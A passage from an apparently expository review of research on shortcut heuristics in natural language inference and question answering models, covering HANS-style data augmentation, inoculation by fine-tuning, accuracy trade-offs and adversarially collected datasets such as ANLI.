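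| Relative clause (overlap) | 18% | 84% | 99% | 100% |
| Adverb at the start ("Probably", "Certainly") | 8% | 84% | 100% | 96% |
| Two clauses joined by "or" or "and" | 1% | 44% | 100% | 100% |
| Main clause beside "unless" or "although" | 0% | 17% | 100% | 97% |
| Clause after "said that" or "remembered that" | 22% | 98% | 99% | 43% |
| Clause after "unless" or "because" | 50% | 100% | 100% | 3% |

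The training clearly worked on adverbs. BERT learned that "Probably the artists saw the authors" does not entail "The artists saw the authors", and it still accepted the same inference from "Certainly". The additions in that run included no adverb examples, so what BERT learned about these words must have come from pre-training or from MNLI. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the other templates taught BERT not to accept every clause in the premise, and so to take the adverb into account. The best of the other three models on adverbs, Decomposable Attention, scored 76% and 66%.

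In the last row of the table, BERT's non-entailment score is high because it labelled nearly every example as non-entailment, even valid inferences such as "The banker ran" from "Because the banker ran, the doctors saw the professors". Its average over the two templates fell from 75% to about 52%, close to chance.

Added examples can teach a model a new shortcut, as happened with passive sentences. After training on MNLI alone, BERT correctly labelled every pair like "The authors were supported by the tourists" and "The tourists supported the authors" as entailment. When McCoy and colleagues left this template out of the added examples, BERT's accuracy on it fell from 100% to 0%, and the other three models also scored 0%. The added examples still included many passives, all labelled "non-entailment", such as "The senators were helped by the managers" paired with "The senators helped the managers".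 McCoy and colleagues think BERT learned to answer "non-entailment" whenever the premise was passive.

In another run, they withheld the non-entailed passives and kept the entailed ones. All four models scored 0%, as they had before the additions. But one-sided additions did not always cause failure. When they kept only the non-entailed examples of one conjunction pattern, BERT still scored 100% on entailed conjunctions such as "The secretaries saw the scientists and the actors", which entails "The secretaries saw the actors".

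### Transfer to comparative sentences

McCoy and colleagues also tested BERT on comparisons from *Evaluating Compositionality in Sentence Embeddings* (Dasgupta, Guo and colleagues, 2018). These were generated from sentences such as "The woman is more cheerful than the man", with the two nouns swapped to make a contradiction. HANS has no comparatives and uses a different vocabulary. Many of the comparisons also describe implausible situations, unlike the sentences in HANS.

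The HANS-like additions raised BERT's accuracy on short contradictory pairs from 28% to 73%. On long pairs, with phrases such as "the dog with glasses in a white dress", accuracy rose only from 26% to 33%. Accuracy on entailed pairs stayed at 100%, but these are easy because the hypothesis repeats the premise in this part of the dataset.

Swapping the two sides of a comparison changes its meaning regardless of phrase length, so a model that had fully learned this rule should have improved on both sets. McCoy and colleagues suspect the results differed because most HANS sentences are short. If so, BERT learned something that extended beyond the thirty templates but still depended partly on how closely a sentence resembled them.

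Length is less of an obstacle when the added examples contain the construction itself. Dasgupta and colleagues retrained InferSent, a 2017 NLI system that uses a recurrent network and has no language-model pre-training beyond its word vectors. They added 40,000 comparisons to SNLI, about 7% of its size, and trained the system from scratch on the mixture. Accuracy on new comparisons rose from about 45% to over 99%. A longer study, *Analyzing machine-learned representations* (Dasgupta, Guo and colleagues, 2019), tested the retrained system on nouns it had never seen, on random vectors in place of words, and on long noun phrases, although the added comparisons had contained only short ones such as "the man". It scored between 82% and 85% on all three tests, while the system trained without the added comparisons scored about 48% on new nouns. The retrained system had learned a rule that was partly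 independent of the words.

### Adding one grammatical transformation

If BERT represents sentence structure and failed HANS only because fine-tuning on MNLI did not teach it to use that structure, a few examples of one construction should improve its performance on several. If BERT does not represent the relevant structure, it should need many examples of each construction, and training on one should help little with the others. *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* (Min, McCoy and colleagues, 2020) tested these predictions with far fewer examples than the HANS-like additions, and without using HANS templates.

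They searched MNLI for sentences whose subject and object are both full noun phrases, then transformed them automatically in two ways. Inversion swaps the subject and object, so "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" becomes "16 El Grecos contain this small collection". The other transformation makes the sentence passive. They paired each new sentence with either its source sentence or the original MNLI premise. As a control, they shuffled the words of MNLI pairs and assigned labels at random.

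Each set came in three sizes: 101, 405 and 1,215 examples. Even the largest was only about 0.3% of the size of MNLI. The table gives BERT's average accuracy on the HANS non-entailment pairs after training with the largest sets:

| Added examples | Overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 5% | 13% |
| Inversion, paired with its source sentence | 73% | 23% | 18% |
| Inversion, paired with the MNLI premise | 44% | 12% | 12% |
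| Passive, paired with its source sentence | 31% | 7% | 17% |
| Passive, paired with the MNLI premise | 54% | 9% | 15% |
| Inversions and passives, paired with their source sentences | 71% | 28% | 22% |
| Shuffled words with random labels | 35% | 6% | 14% |

Inversion worked best when Min and colleagues paired the inverted sentence with its source. The two sentences then have almost the same words, so only the word order shows that the inference is invalid. An original MNLI premise may share few words with the inverted sentence, which makes it a weaker counterexample to the overlap rule. The shuffled pairs did not produce a significant improvement, so the examples had to show both that overlap is unreliable and how word order affects meaning.

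BERT learned from the inverted sentences even though they were often strange ("A lot of noise made the carriage") and some had the wrong label. For example, if the buyer met the seller, then the seller probably met the buyer.

Adding 1,215 inversions raised accuracy on plain subject-object swaps from 19% to 100%. Accuracy also rose on constructions absent from the added examples: from 41% to 89% for sentences with prepositional phrases, from 33% to 83% for relative clauses, and from 45% to 81% for conjunctions. Min and colleagues take this as evidence that BERT already had the grammatical knowledge and needed only training examples that required it.

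Non-entailed passives were an exception. Adding inversions raised accuracy on them only from 1% to 13%, and adding passives instead left it at 1%. Min and colleagues suggest that pre-training may not give BERT a usable representation of passives. HANS-like examples can close this gap, since BERT reached 100% on every overlap template, including the passives, with about 1,000 examples of each.

Transfer to the narrower heuristics was also weak. In one subsequence case, which pairs the premise "The managers near the scientist shouted" with the hypothesis "The scientist shouted", accuracy rose only from 12% to 23%. On pairs where the premise joins two clauses with "or", it rose from 1% to 3%. Learning to check who did what to whom does not teach a model that "or" leaves both clauses uncertain.

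Every inverted pair had the label non-entailment, and BERT began rejecting too many overlapping pairs. Its accuracy on entailed overlap pairs fell from 96% to 77%. A 405-example mixture of inversions and passives, which included some entailed pairs, kept that accuracy at 92% and raised accuracy on non-entailed overlap pairs to 64%. On HANS overall, the mixture scored 65%, and the same number of inversions alone scored 63%. This small difference is consistent with the results for one-sided passives in the withheld-template tests. When added examples always pair a pattern with one label, the model can learn to use that pattern as a shortcut.

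The gain from a few hundred inversions still compares well with gains from recent methods that leave the data unchanged. Ravuru and Srivastava changed the training procedure to try to make BERT rely less on shortcuts that their system had discovered. Its accuracy on non-entailed overlap pairs rose from about 10% to 54%, although the results varied widely between runs. Inversion had produced a similar gain of about 45 points from a higher starting level. However, Min and colleagues had to know the shortcut in advance to use inversion, whereas the newer system searched for shortcuts itself.

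### Varying one property at a time

In the HANS experiments, a new template usually differs from the old ones in several ways at once. *Diversify Your Datasets* (Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues, 2019) changed one property of the examples at a time. It extended inoculation by fine-tuning, a diagnostic in which researchers briefly train a finished model on challenge examples. If the model's score rises, researchers usually conclude that the original data had a gap. Rozen and colleagues objected that the score could also rise because the model had learned the quirks of the challenge set.

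They studied two kinds of inference, using a BERT model that they had already fine-tuned on MNLI:

- Dative alternation relates "I baked him a cake" to "I baked a cake for him". The contradictions drop the thing given, so "promised to lend Italy some of their land" becomes "promised to lend Italy".
- Numerical reasoning uses "more than" and "less than". "My marriage lasted more than 7 years" entails "more than 2 years" and contradicts "less than 5 years".

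Rozen and colleagues took about thirty premises from MNLI for each kind of inference and replaced at least four parts of each with blanks. Online workers supplied six ways to fill each blank, which combined to give hundreds of premises per template. Before any further training, BERT labelled almost all the dative pairs as entailments, so it scored 99.9% on entailments and 2% on contradictions. On the numerical pairs, which have three possible labels, it scored 40%.

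With a varied training set, BERT appeared to learn both dative alternation and numerical reasoning. It reached about 90% on dative contradictions after 4,000 examples and did well on numerical reasoning after about 10,000. In both tests, the training and test examples came from different templates. Under the usual interpretation of inoculation, these results mean that MNLI simply lacked the relevant examples.

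The controlled tests supported this conclusion for datives but not for numbers. For datives, Rozen and colleagues first varied grammatical complexity. Simple templates had fewer than 16 words, while complex ones had more than 25 and placed the verb deeper in the sentence. A model trained on simple sentences did well on other simple sentences, but it did worse on complex ones than a model trained on complex sentences. Training on complex sentences also worked for simple ones. Rozen and colleagues then kept the templates the same and changed the main verb. The model was about as accurate on verbs missing from the added training examples as on verbs that appeared in them. A useful dative set therefore needs varied sentence structures but not a long list of verbs.

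Numerical reasoning showed almost the opposite pattern. Complexity mattered little, with a gap of at most 3.2 points after 3,000 examples, perhaps because the model only had to compare two short phrases. But when Rozen and colleagues trained the model on numbers from 30 to 49 and tested it on 60 to 79 or 200 to 299, accuracy stayed below 70% even after 20,000 examples and seemed to have levelled off, though it was much higher on numbers within the training range.

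There are only 400 ordered pairs of numbers from 30 to 49, so each pair would appear about fifty times on average in 20,000 examples. Rozen and colleagues think the model mostly memorised which number in each pair was larger. Testing on the same range would not have revealed this memorisation, and training on more examples from that range would not have fixed it.

### Diversity and size

These experiments suggest that the number and diversity of added examples matter for different reasons. A model needs enough examples to learn a pattern. With 101 inversions, BERT scored only 53% on subject-object swaps, but with 405 it scored 100%. Tripling the number to 1,215 raised accuracy on all non-entailed overlap pairs only from 71% to 73%, and correcting the remaining errors required different examples.

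Machine-generated data can also make a training set larger without adding much evidence against a shortcut. Zhang and Pavlick used a Llama-2-7B model trained on MNLI to generate 1.8 million new pairs. Of the 26,554 pairs with full word overlap, 92% were labelled entailment, compared with 90% in MNLI, so the generator had reproduced the imbalance. In most of their settings, further training on the generated pairs raised HANS accuracy less, or lowered it more, than training on the original MNLI pairs.

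Diversity helps by separating the intended feature from properties that happen to accompany it in the added examples. If all the added passives are non-entailments, or all the numbers lie between 30 and 49, the model can fit them without learning a rule that works beyond those examples. Diversity matters most for properties that the model does not already generalise across. BERT could already handle an unfamiliar dative verb, so varying the verbs helped little, but it could not generalise from comparing 35 and 42 to comparing 235 and 242.

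A longer list of words or phrases is not enough if each one appears in only one kind of example. Dasgupta and colleagues showed this in 2019 by giving InferSent three training sets of 10,000 comparisons each. Half of each set was "same-word" comparisons, which change only the word order, and half was "more/less" comparisons, which replace "more" with "less". They divided 920 noun phrases into two equal groups. One training set used only the first group, in both kinds of comparison. The other two also included the second group, but only in one kind of comparison.

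| Second group of phrases in training | Second group tested in more/less comparisons | Second group tested in same-word comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | 96% | 96% |
| Only in more/less comparisons | 99.7% | 68% |
| Only in same-word comparisons | 61% | 99.96% |

The sets with 920 phrases were more diverse by phrase count than the set with 460, but they gave worse results when a phrase was tested in a kind of comparison where it had not appeared in training. InferSent applied the rules well to new phrases but poorly to phrases it had seen in only one kind of comparison. To avoid this, the added data must combine phrases and constructions freely, so that the phrase does not reveal the construction.

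Dasgupta and colleagues point out that covering every phrase in every construction would take a combinatorially large number of examples. BERT's success with new dative verbs and withheld adverbs suggests that pre-training may reduce that number, but a developer cannot tell in advance which combinations pre-training covers. Rozen and colleagues found the number-range failure only because they had kept some ranges out of training.

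## The effect on in-distribution accuracy

When counterexamples make a model stop using a shortcut, its in-distribution accuracy may fall. How far it falls depends largely on how well the model performs with the intended feature alone, and on whether the developer mixes the counterexamples with the original data or trains on them separately.

### Why a loss can be unavoidable

Suppose a task has two equally common labels. The intended feature points to the correct label 90% of the time, and a single shortcut does so 95% of the time. The two are independent given the label, which means that among examples with the same label, the shortcut is no more likely to be right when the intended feature is right. On average, 1,000 examples divide up like this:

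- Both point to the correct label in 855.
- Only the shortcut does in 95.
- Only the intended feature does in 45.
- Neither does in 5.

When the shortcut and the intended feature indicate the same label, the best predictor chooses that label. When they disagree, the shortcut is right in 95 cases and the intended feature in 45, so the best predictor uses the shortcut. It therefore always predicts the label the shortcut indicates, and its accuracy is 95%.

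Now suppose a developer balances the training data by adding counterexamples until the shortcut is right only half the time. The shortcut then carries no information about the label, and the best predictor follows the intended feature. On new examples from the original source, it scores 90%. No improvement in training could recover the lost five points without using the shortcut again. In return, the predictor's accuracy no longer depends on whether the shortcut holds:

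| How often the shortcut is right in the test data | Predictor trained on the original data | Predictor trained on balanced data |
|---|---|---|
| 95% (the original source) | 95% | 90% |
| 50% | 50% | 90% |
| 5% | 5% | 90% |

*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) analyses a general version of this example with any number of shortcuts. With unlimited data, logistic regression gives each feature a weight of ln(*r* / (1 − *r*)), where *r* is the share of training examples in which that feature is right. The model adds up the weights of the features that point to each label and predicts the label with the larger total. The intended feature is right in 90% of examples, so its weight is ln 9, or about 2.2. The shortcut is right in 95%, so its weight is ln 19, or about 2.9, and the model follows the shortcut whenever the two disagree. If the shortcut were right in only 50% of examples, its weight would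 be ln 1, which is zero.

The intended feature outweighs the shortcut well before the data are balanced, because the shortcut's vote only has to fall below the intended feature's vote of 2.2. If the intended feature is right in 90% of the counterexamples too, adding 56 of them to every 1,000 original examples is enough, since the shortcut is then right in 950 of 1,056 cases, just under 90%. At that point the ideal predictor loses the full five points of in-distribution accuracy, and further counterexamples don't reduce it any more. A real model would probably change more gradually.

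With one shortcut, the loss in accuracy equals the shortcut's reliability minus the intended feature's, or zero if the intended feature is at least as reliable. Several less reliable shortcuts can still cause a loss if together they outweigh the intended feature. For example, two independent shortcuts that are each right 85% of the time have combined log-odds of about 3.5 when they agree. The best predictor then takes a majority vote of all three features and scores 95.2%, about five points more than the intended feature alone.

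### When giving up the shortcut costs nothing

Balancing doesn't reduce the best achievable in-distribution accuracy if the intended feature is always right. In that case, the intended feature and the shortcut are both right in 950 of 1,000 examples, and only the intended feature is right in the other 50. The best predictor already follows the intended feature before balancing, so it scores 100% both before and after.

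A trained model may still need the counterexamples. Alavi also considers training data in which the intended feature and the shortcut are both always right. Relying on the shortcut then adds no accuracy, so a model could drop it without losing any. But gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a model's weights, spreads the weight across both features and gives more to the one with the stronger signal in the input. If that is the shortcut, the model will fail wherever the shortcut is reversed. Hermann and colleagues found a similar preference for strong signals in neural networks.

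For a real model, the 90% in the example would be how often the model can work out the intended feature. In NLI, the meaning of the two sentences determines the label, apart from annotation mistakes, but a weak model often gets that meaning wrong. Two models trained on the same data can therefore lose different amounts of in-distribution accuracy when they stop using the same shortcut.

The loss also depends on how many examples the shortcut covers. MNLI's 2,419 training pairs with full word overlap make up about 0.6% of the training set. If a model switched from labelling all of these pairs as entailment to labelling them all as non-entailment, it would lose 2,158 correct answers and gain 261. On test data with the same proportions, its accuracy would fall by about half a percentage point. A larger loss after adding counterexamples to the overlap rule must have another cause, such as a change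 in how the model treats partial overlap.

These calculations assume unlimited training data. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (2020) identifies another way accuracy can fall, in models with more adjustable weights than training examples. Many settings of the weights then fit the data perfectly, and the biases of the training procedure determine which one it reaches. Deleting a shortcut from the inputs can lead training to a less accurate setting, even when the intended features are noise-free and remain intact. This is only indirect evidence about counterexamples, which leave the shortcut in the inputs but change how often it predicts the correct label.

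The trade-off between robustness and accuracy is still a concern for large language models. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reviews methods for making these models less sensitive to changes in their input, and identifies this trade-off as the most studied limit on such methods. The proposed explanation is that a less sensitive model also picks up fewer of the fine distinctions needed for the highest accuracy. However, the review covers many kinds of altered input, most of which need not involve a shortcut.

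### Inoculation by fine-tuning

In an experiment, the loss could come from a shortcut that the model has given up or from a new rule that it has picked up from the added examples. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, proposed the diagnostic that Rozen and colleagues later extended, which helps to tell these apart. It has three steps:

1. Train a model on the original data and measure its accuracy on the original test set and the challenge set. The difference is the performance gap.
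2. Continue training on a small number of challenge examples, with no original examples mixed in. Stop when accuracy on the original development set, a held-out portion used to guide training, has not improved for five epochs.
3. Measure both accuracies again.

Liu and colleagues interpret the result in one of three ways:

- If the gap closes and original accuracy holds, the original data probably lacked a kind of example that the model could easily learn.
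- If neither accuracy changes, the weakness probably lies in the model.
- If original accuracy falls, whatever happens on the challenge set, the challenge data conflict with the original data in some way. For example, the balance of labels may differ, or one dataset may contain a cue that the other lacks.

They applied the diagnostic to six challenge sets, training on at most 1,000 examples from each. Five were NLI "stress tests" that Naik and colleagues generated automatically in 2018, mostly by altering MNLI pairs. The sixth was Adversarial SQuAD, which Jia and Liang built in 2017 by adding a misleading sentence to the end of SQuAD passages. The NLI models were ESIM and Decomposable Attention, and the reading comprehension models were BiDAF (2017) and QANet (2018).

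| Challenge set | What it contains | Effect on the performance gap | Original accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | "and true is true" added to the hypothesis | ESIM closed over 90% of it with 100 examples | Stayed high |
| Negation | "and false is not true" added to the hypothesis | ESIM closed over 90% of it with 100 examples | Stayed high |
| Spelling errors | A misspelled word | Little change | Little change |
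| Length mismatch | "and true is true" added to the premise five times | Little change | Little change |
| Numerical reasoning | Pairs that require arithmetic or comparison | Closed completely, with 100 examples for ESIM and 750 for Decomposable Attention | Fell substantially |
| Adversarial SQuAD | A misleading final sentence | BiDAF closed over 60% of it with 400 examples | Fell by 7% for BiDAF |

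Adapting to the word overlap and negation sets had little effect on in-distribution accuracy, probably because a model only has to learn to ignore a fixed phrase. MNLI sentences rarely end in "and true is true", so ignoring the phrase does not affect accuracy on them. The result is therefore weak evidence about the overlap rule tested by HANS. As McCoy and colleagues point out, the added phrase makes the two sentences overlap less, so a model could pass this stress test and still follow the overlap rule.

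Fine-tuning on the spelling and length sets did not reduce in-distribution accuracy, but the models did not learn from them either. Liu and colleagues also tried a version of ESIM that reads individual characters as well as whole words, and it did no better on misspellings. On the length set, ESIM started only 2.5% below its original accuracy, and fine-tuning did not close the gap.

### Where the numerical reasoning loss came from

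ESIM closed the gap on numerical reasoning with so few examples that Liu and colleagues doubted it had learned to reason about numbers. They looked for patterns in the challenge set and found that three rules, applied in order, label about 82% of its 7,596 examples correctly:

| Rule | Examples it applies to | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| If neither sentence contains "more than" or "less than", answer "contradiction" | 1,235 | 1,235 |
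| If the hypothesis contains either phrase, answer "neutral" | 2,664 | 2,532 |
| If only the premise contains either phrase, answer "entailment" | 3,697 | 2,466 |

None of these rules requires comparing two numbers, and they would all do badly on MNLI. Most ordinary sentence pairs contain neither phrase, so the first rule would label most of MNLI as contradictions. Even a partial shift towards it could greatly reduce accuracy. Liu and colleagues did not show that ESIM had learned these exact rules, but because such rules exist, a high score on the challenge set is not evidence of numerical reasoning.

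The five-point loss in the worked example came from giving up a useful shortcut, but here the model most likely lost accuracy because it adopted a new one that fails on the original data. Better challenge examples could avoid this kind of loss, since numerical reasoning itself does not conflict with MNLI.

A sixth stress test, which replaces words with their opposites, has the same problem in an extreme form. The correct label is always "contradiction", so a model could master the test by giving that answer to everything, which would greatly reduce its original accuracy. Liu and colleagues therefore left the test out of the main analysis.

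In Adversarial SQuAD, the likely new shortcut is the position of the misleading sentence. In one passage, Peyton Manning breaks an age record held by John Elway, who won Super Bowl XXXIII at 38. The question is which quarterback was 38 in that game. The adversarial version adds an invented sentence at the end about "Quarterback Jeff Dean" and "Champ Bowl XXXIV". A model can avoid being misled by ignoring the last sentence, and Jia and Liang had already found that models trained on these examples do so. But in ordinary SQuAD the last sentence sometimes contains the answer, so a model that ignores it can get those questions wrong.

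The losses that Liu and colleagues reported may be larger than necessary. They tried several learning rates, which control how far each training step changes the weights, and reported the results for the one that gave the highest challenge accuracy. Another rate might have kept more of the original accuracy in exchange for a smaller gain in challenge accuracy.

### Losses on questions about tables

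In *Is My Model Using the Right Evidence?*, Gupta, Bhat and colleagues (2021) applied inoculation to RoBERTa-large using InfoTabS, an NLI dataset of 23,738 pairs in which each premise is a table from a Wikipedia article. For example, a table giving the release date, genre and length of the album *Breakfast in America* entails the hypothesis that it is a pop album 46 minutes long.

The model relied heavily on patterns in the hypothesis. When Gupta and colleagues deleted the table rows needed to judge a hypothesis, the correct answer became "neutral", but the model still answered "entailment" or "contradiction" in over 70% of the cases where it had done so before. A classifier that saw only the hypotheses scored 60.5% on the standard test set, compared with 74.9% for RoBERTa, which also saw the tables.

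They made two kinds of challenge example. The first edits the hypothesis, for instance by changing 46 minutes to 56, which turns an entailment into a contradiction. The second edits the table, such as by giving an album the running time of a film. They then fine-tuned the trained model on 100, 200 or 300 examples of one kind and tested it on the three original test sets. One resembles the training data, another has hypotheses reworded to mislead a model that relies on particular words, and the third has tables on new topics.

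| Examples used for further fine-tuning | Standard test set | Reworded hypotheses | New topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.9% | 65.6% | 64.9% |
| 100 edited hypotheses | 67.4% | 62.2% | 58.5% |
| 300 edited hypotheses | 67.2% | 61.8% | 58.6% |
| 100 altered tables | 69.7% | 63.9% | 59.7% |
| 300 altered tables | 67.3% | 62.2% | 57.6% |

The gains on difficult examples were about as large as these losses. On new edited hypotheses whose correct label had changed, accuracy rose from 51.5% to 57.9% after 100 training examples. On new altered tables whose correct label had changed, it rose from 44.0% to 50.4% after 100 examples and to 52.1% after 300.

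Gupta and colleagues suggest that the model uses cues in the original dataset that fail on the challenge examples, and vice versa. The edited hypotheses probably also reduced accuracy because they included no neutral pairs. After the researchers trained the model on 100 edited hypotheses, accuracy fell by less than one point on a sample of original entailment and contradiction pairs, but by more than seven on the full standard test set, which also has neutral pairs. Most of the loss was therefore probably on neutral pairs, and including some in the added data might have prevented it.

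On original entailment and contradiction pairs alone, accuracy fell from 72.0% to about 66%, similar to the loss on the full test set, so the missing label cannot explain the loss from altered tables. This loss is consistent with Gupta and colleagues' explanation, although they did not directly test which cues the model had dropped or learned.

### Choosing which challenge examples to use

A more careful choice of examples might reduce the loss of accuracy. Chen and Tanrikulu (2024), in *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation*, tested this on ELECTRA-small, a pre-trained model that they had fine-tuned on SQuAD. Only 728 of their 1,787 Adversarial SQuAD examples contained a misleading sentence. They compared a random selection from the whole set, a random selection from those 728, and a selection of the most "ambiguous" examples.

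Chen and Tanrikulu identified ambiguous questions by training the model on the challenge set for five epochs and scoring its answer to each question by how many words it shared with the correct answer. They treated the questions whose scores varied most between epochs as the most ambiguous. They then went back to the original model and fine-tuned it for one epoch on each selection.

They also tested whether the model had learned to ignore the last sentence, by shuffling the sentences of each Adversarial SQuAD passage. A final test used TriviaQA, a separate dataset of trivia questions. The table gives exact match, the percentage of questions for which the model's answer is identical to a reference answer:

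| Examples used for further fine-tuning | SQuAD | Adversarial SQuAD | Adversarial SQuAD, shuffled | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.5 | 63.6 | 61.6 | 42.4 |
| 700 random | 76.4 | 74.6 | 67.0 | 40.5 |
| 700 with misleading sentences | 75.5 | 75.4 | 68.3 | 38.2 |
| 500 most ambiguous | 75.8 | 76.9 | 68.2 | 39.6 |

Chen and Tanrikulu conclude that choosing ambiguous examples lowers ordinary accuracy less than the other methods do. Their table supports this only when the comparison is with misleading examples alone. Ambiguous examples lowered the SQuAD score by 2.8 points, compared with 2.2 for random examples, and also lowered the TriviaQA score more. The advantage of ambiguous examples is a higher score on Adversarial SQuAD with fewer examples.

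The results on shuffled passages support the suspicion that some of the improvement came from the position of the misleading sentence. Random examples raised the score by 11 points when that sentence came last, but by only 5.4 when it could appear anywhere. For ambiguous examples, the gains were 13.3 and 6.6 points. In both cases, about half of the improvement disappeared when position was no longer a clue. The remaining gains may also be overestimates, because Chen and Tanrikulu do not describe setting aside any Adversarial SQuAD questions for testing only.

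### Mixing new examples with the original data

Inoculation takes a model that has already been trained and trains it further on challenge examples alone. If the model learns a rule that works on those examples but fails on the original ones, nothing in this stage of training corrects it, although a developer can stop early. When training mixes both kinds of example, such a rule produces errors on the original data, and those errors move the weights away from it.

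McCoy and colleagues used such a mixture when they retrained their four models with HANS-like examples. The additions had these effects on MNLI test accuracy:

| Model | MNLI only | MNLI plus HANS-like examples |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 84.1% | 84.4% |
| ESIM | 77.3% | 77.6% |
| Decomposable Attention | 72.4% | 66.0% |
| SPINN | 67.0% | 63.9% |

BERT and ESIM learned the distinctions in HANS without a measurable loss of in-distribution accuracy. Each gained 0.3 points, which is too little to count as an improvement. Pre-training cannot be the only reason accuracy did not fall, because ESIM had no language-model pre-training.

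Decomposable Attention lost 6.4 points, over ten times the half-point estimate for a model that only reversed its answer on fully overlapping pairs. Decomposable Attention ignores word order, so it could not properly fit many of the added examples. It may have reduced its errors on them by changing how it used overlap or particular words throughout MNLI. Inability to fit the added examples probably does not explain SPINN's loss, because SPINN scored at least 90% on every part of HANS after the same training. Mixing therefore does not guarantee that a model will keep its original accuracy, even when it learns the new examples well. McCoy and colleagues do not explain either loss.

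Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, allow a direct comparison between mixing and training on new data alone. Their original data were 23,100 questions from a version of Natural Questions, a dataset of queries that people had typed into a search engine. They also had workers write new questions about Wikipedia passages, some while trying to make a model answer wrongly and others under ordinary instructions. These are BERT-large's exact match scores on the original development set:

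| Fine-tuning data | Number of questions | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| Original questions | 23,100 | 73.3 |
| Smaller set of original questions | 11,300 | 66.1 |
| New questions written under ordinary instructions | 11,300 | 48.6 |
| New questions written to fool BERT, whether or not they did | 11,300 | 46.4 |
| New questions that did fool BERT | 11,300 | 34.5 |
| Original questions plus those that fooled BERT | 34,400 | 72.2 |
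| Original questions plus the ordinary new ones | 34,400 | 72.1 |

Training only on questions that fooled BERT gave a score 38.8 points lower than training on the original data. About 7 of those points reflect the smaller number of questions, since BERT's score fell from 73.3 to 66.1 when it was trained on only 11,300 original ones. Replacing these with the same number of ordinary new questions lowered the score by another 17.5 points. A likely reason is that people who have just read a passage ask different questions from people using a search engine. Using only new questions that fooled BERT lowered the score by the remaining 14 points.

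Most of those 14 points come from keeping only the questions that fooled BERT. When the training set was a random sample of all the questions workers wrote to try to fool it, the score was only 2.2 points lower than with ordinary questions. Selecting the questions BERT got wrong therefore moved the data further from the original source than the workers' attempts to fool it did.

Adding the original questions back removed nearly all of the loss. BERT scored 72.2 when trained on both kinds of question, 1.1 points below the original 73.3. RoBERTa-large and ELECTRA-large lost 0.9 and 1.5 points with the same mixture. Adding ordinary new questions lowered BERT's score just as much, so its small loss does not seem specific to adversarial data.

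The comparison still favours the mixture, which has about 50% more questions than the original set. Kaushik and colleagues did not train a model on 34,400 original questions. BERT gained 7.2 points when the number of original questions rose from 11,300 to 23,100, so adding more might have raised its score above 73.3. The adversarial questions may therefore have lowered BERT's score by more than 1.1 points compared with putting the same effort into more original questions.

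## Training on examples written to fool a model

In adversarial data collection, people write examples while interacting with a model and try to make it answer wrongly. They can find counterexamples to shortcuts that nobody has identified, whereas a developer writing a template has to know which shortcut it should break. Researchers disagree about how much training on these examples improves a model. The results depend on the test, which examples the developer keeps, and how many rounds of writing and retraining there are.

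### The collection loop

A typical version of the procedure is the one that Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, ran with online workers:

1. A writer receives a passage and a target label, such as "contradiction", and writes a hypothesis to match.
2. A live model labels the pair, and the writer sees the probability it gives to each label.
3. If the model chooses the target label, the writer tries again, with up to five tries in the first round and ten in later rounds. If it chooses another label, the writer notes why it may have gone wrong.
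4. Two other workers check each pair that fooled the model, and a third breaks ties. The writer earns a bonus if they confirm the label.
5. The researchers set aside some of the confirmed pairs as a test set and train a new model on the rest of the new data together with the old.
6. The next round begins with the new model, which the old tricks should fool less often.

The label check matters because a writer who mislabels a pair will seem to have fooled a model that answered correctly. In the first round, the model disagreed with the writer on 29.7% of pairs, but the checkers confirmed an error on only 18.3%. In each of the next two rounds, they confirmed only about half of the apparent errors.

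### Three rounds of Adversarial NLI

The first round used BERT-large, trained on SNLI and MNLI, and passages from Wikipedia. Nie and colleagues switched to RoBERTa for the second and third rounds. They trained several copies and picked one at random for each turn, which made it harder for writers to exploit the quirks of a single copy. The third round added news, fiction, debates and other kinds of text. The resulting dataset, Adversarial NLI (ANLI), has 162,865 training pairs, including pairs that the model labelled correctly, which nobody checked.

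Writers found the later models harder to fool. The share of confirmed errors fell from 18.3% in the first round to 8.1% in the second, and to 6.9% for the Wikipedia passages in the third. The new training data does not explain the whole drop, because the later models used RoBERTa, which was already stronger than BERT.

BERT's accuracy on the three test sets gives a better idea of what each round of data added:

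| BERT's training data | Round 1 test | Round 2 test | Round 3 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI and MNLI | 0.0% | 28.9% | 28.8% |
| The same plus round 1 | 44.2% | 32.6% | 29.3% |
| The same plus rounds 1 and 2 | 57.3% | 45.2% | 33.4% |
| The same plus all three rounds | 57.2% | 49.0% | 46.1% |

The model scores zero on the round 1 test because that test contains only pairs that fooled it. Guessing would score 33%. The first two rounds of data helped little with the tests from later rounds. The round 1 data raised accuracy by 44 points on the round 1 test, but by less than four on round 2 and by half a point on round 3. The round 2 data then added about 13 points on each of the first two tests, but only four on round 3. Part of this gap arises because writers in round 2 faced a model already trained on the round 1 data, so they had to find other ways to fool it.

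Adversarial pairs improved accuracy even when the amount of training data stayed the same. When Nie and colleagues replaced part of SNLI and MNLI with the same number of adversarial pairs, RoBERTa's accuracy rose from 45.1% to 72.6% on round 1 development pairs and from 27.1% to 42.0% on round 3, and barely changed on SNLI and MNLI.

Nie and colleagues also tested their models on the automatically generated stress tests that Liu and colleagues had used for inoculation, which were not written to fool these models. Adding ANLI to RoBERTa's training data raised accuracy on numerical reasoning from 62.1% to 80.6% and on opposites by four or five points. Nie and colleagues' comparison does not support their claim that it also helped with negation and word overlap. RoBERTa scored 61.9% on negation without ANLI and about 62% with it, and its word overlap score fell slightly.

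The model improved most on a weakness that writers had exploited heavily. In a sample of 500 pairs from each round, 38% of round 1 pairs and 32% of round 2 pairs involved numbers or quantities, often dates and ages. A process that relies on writers' inventiveness may leave a shortcut in place if few writers find it or if they find an easier trick first.

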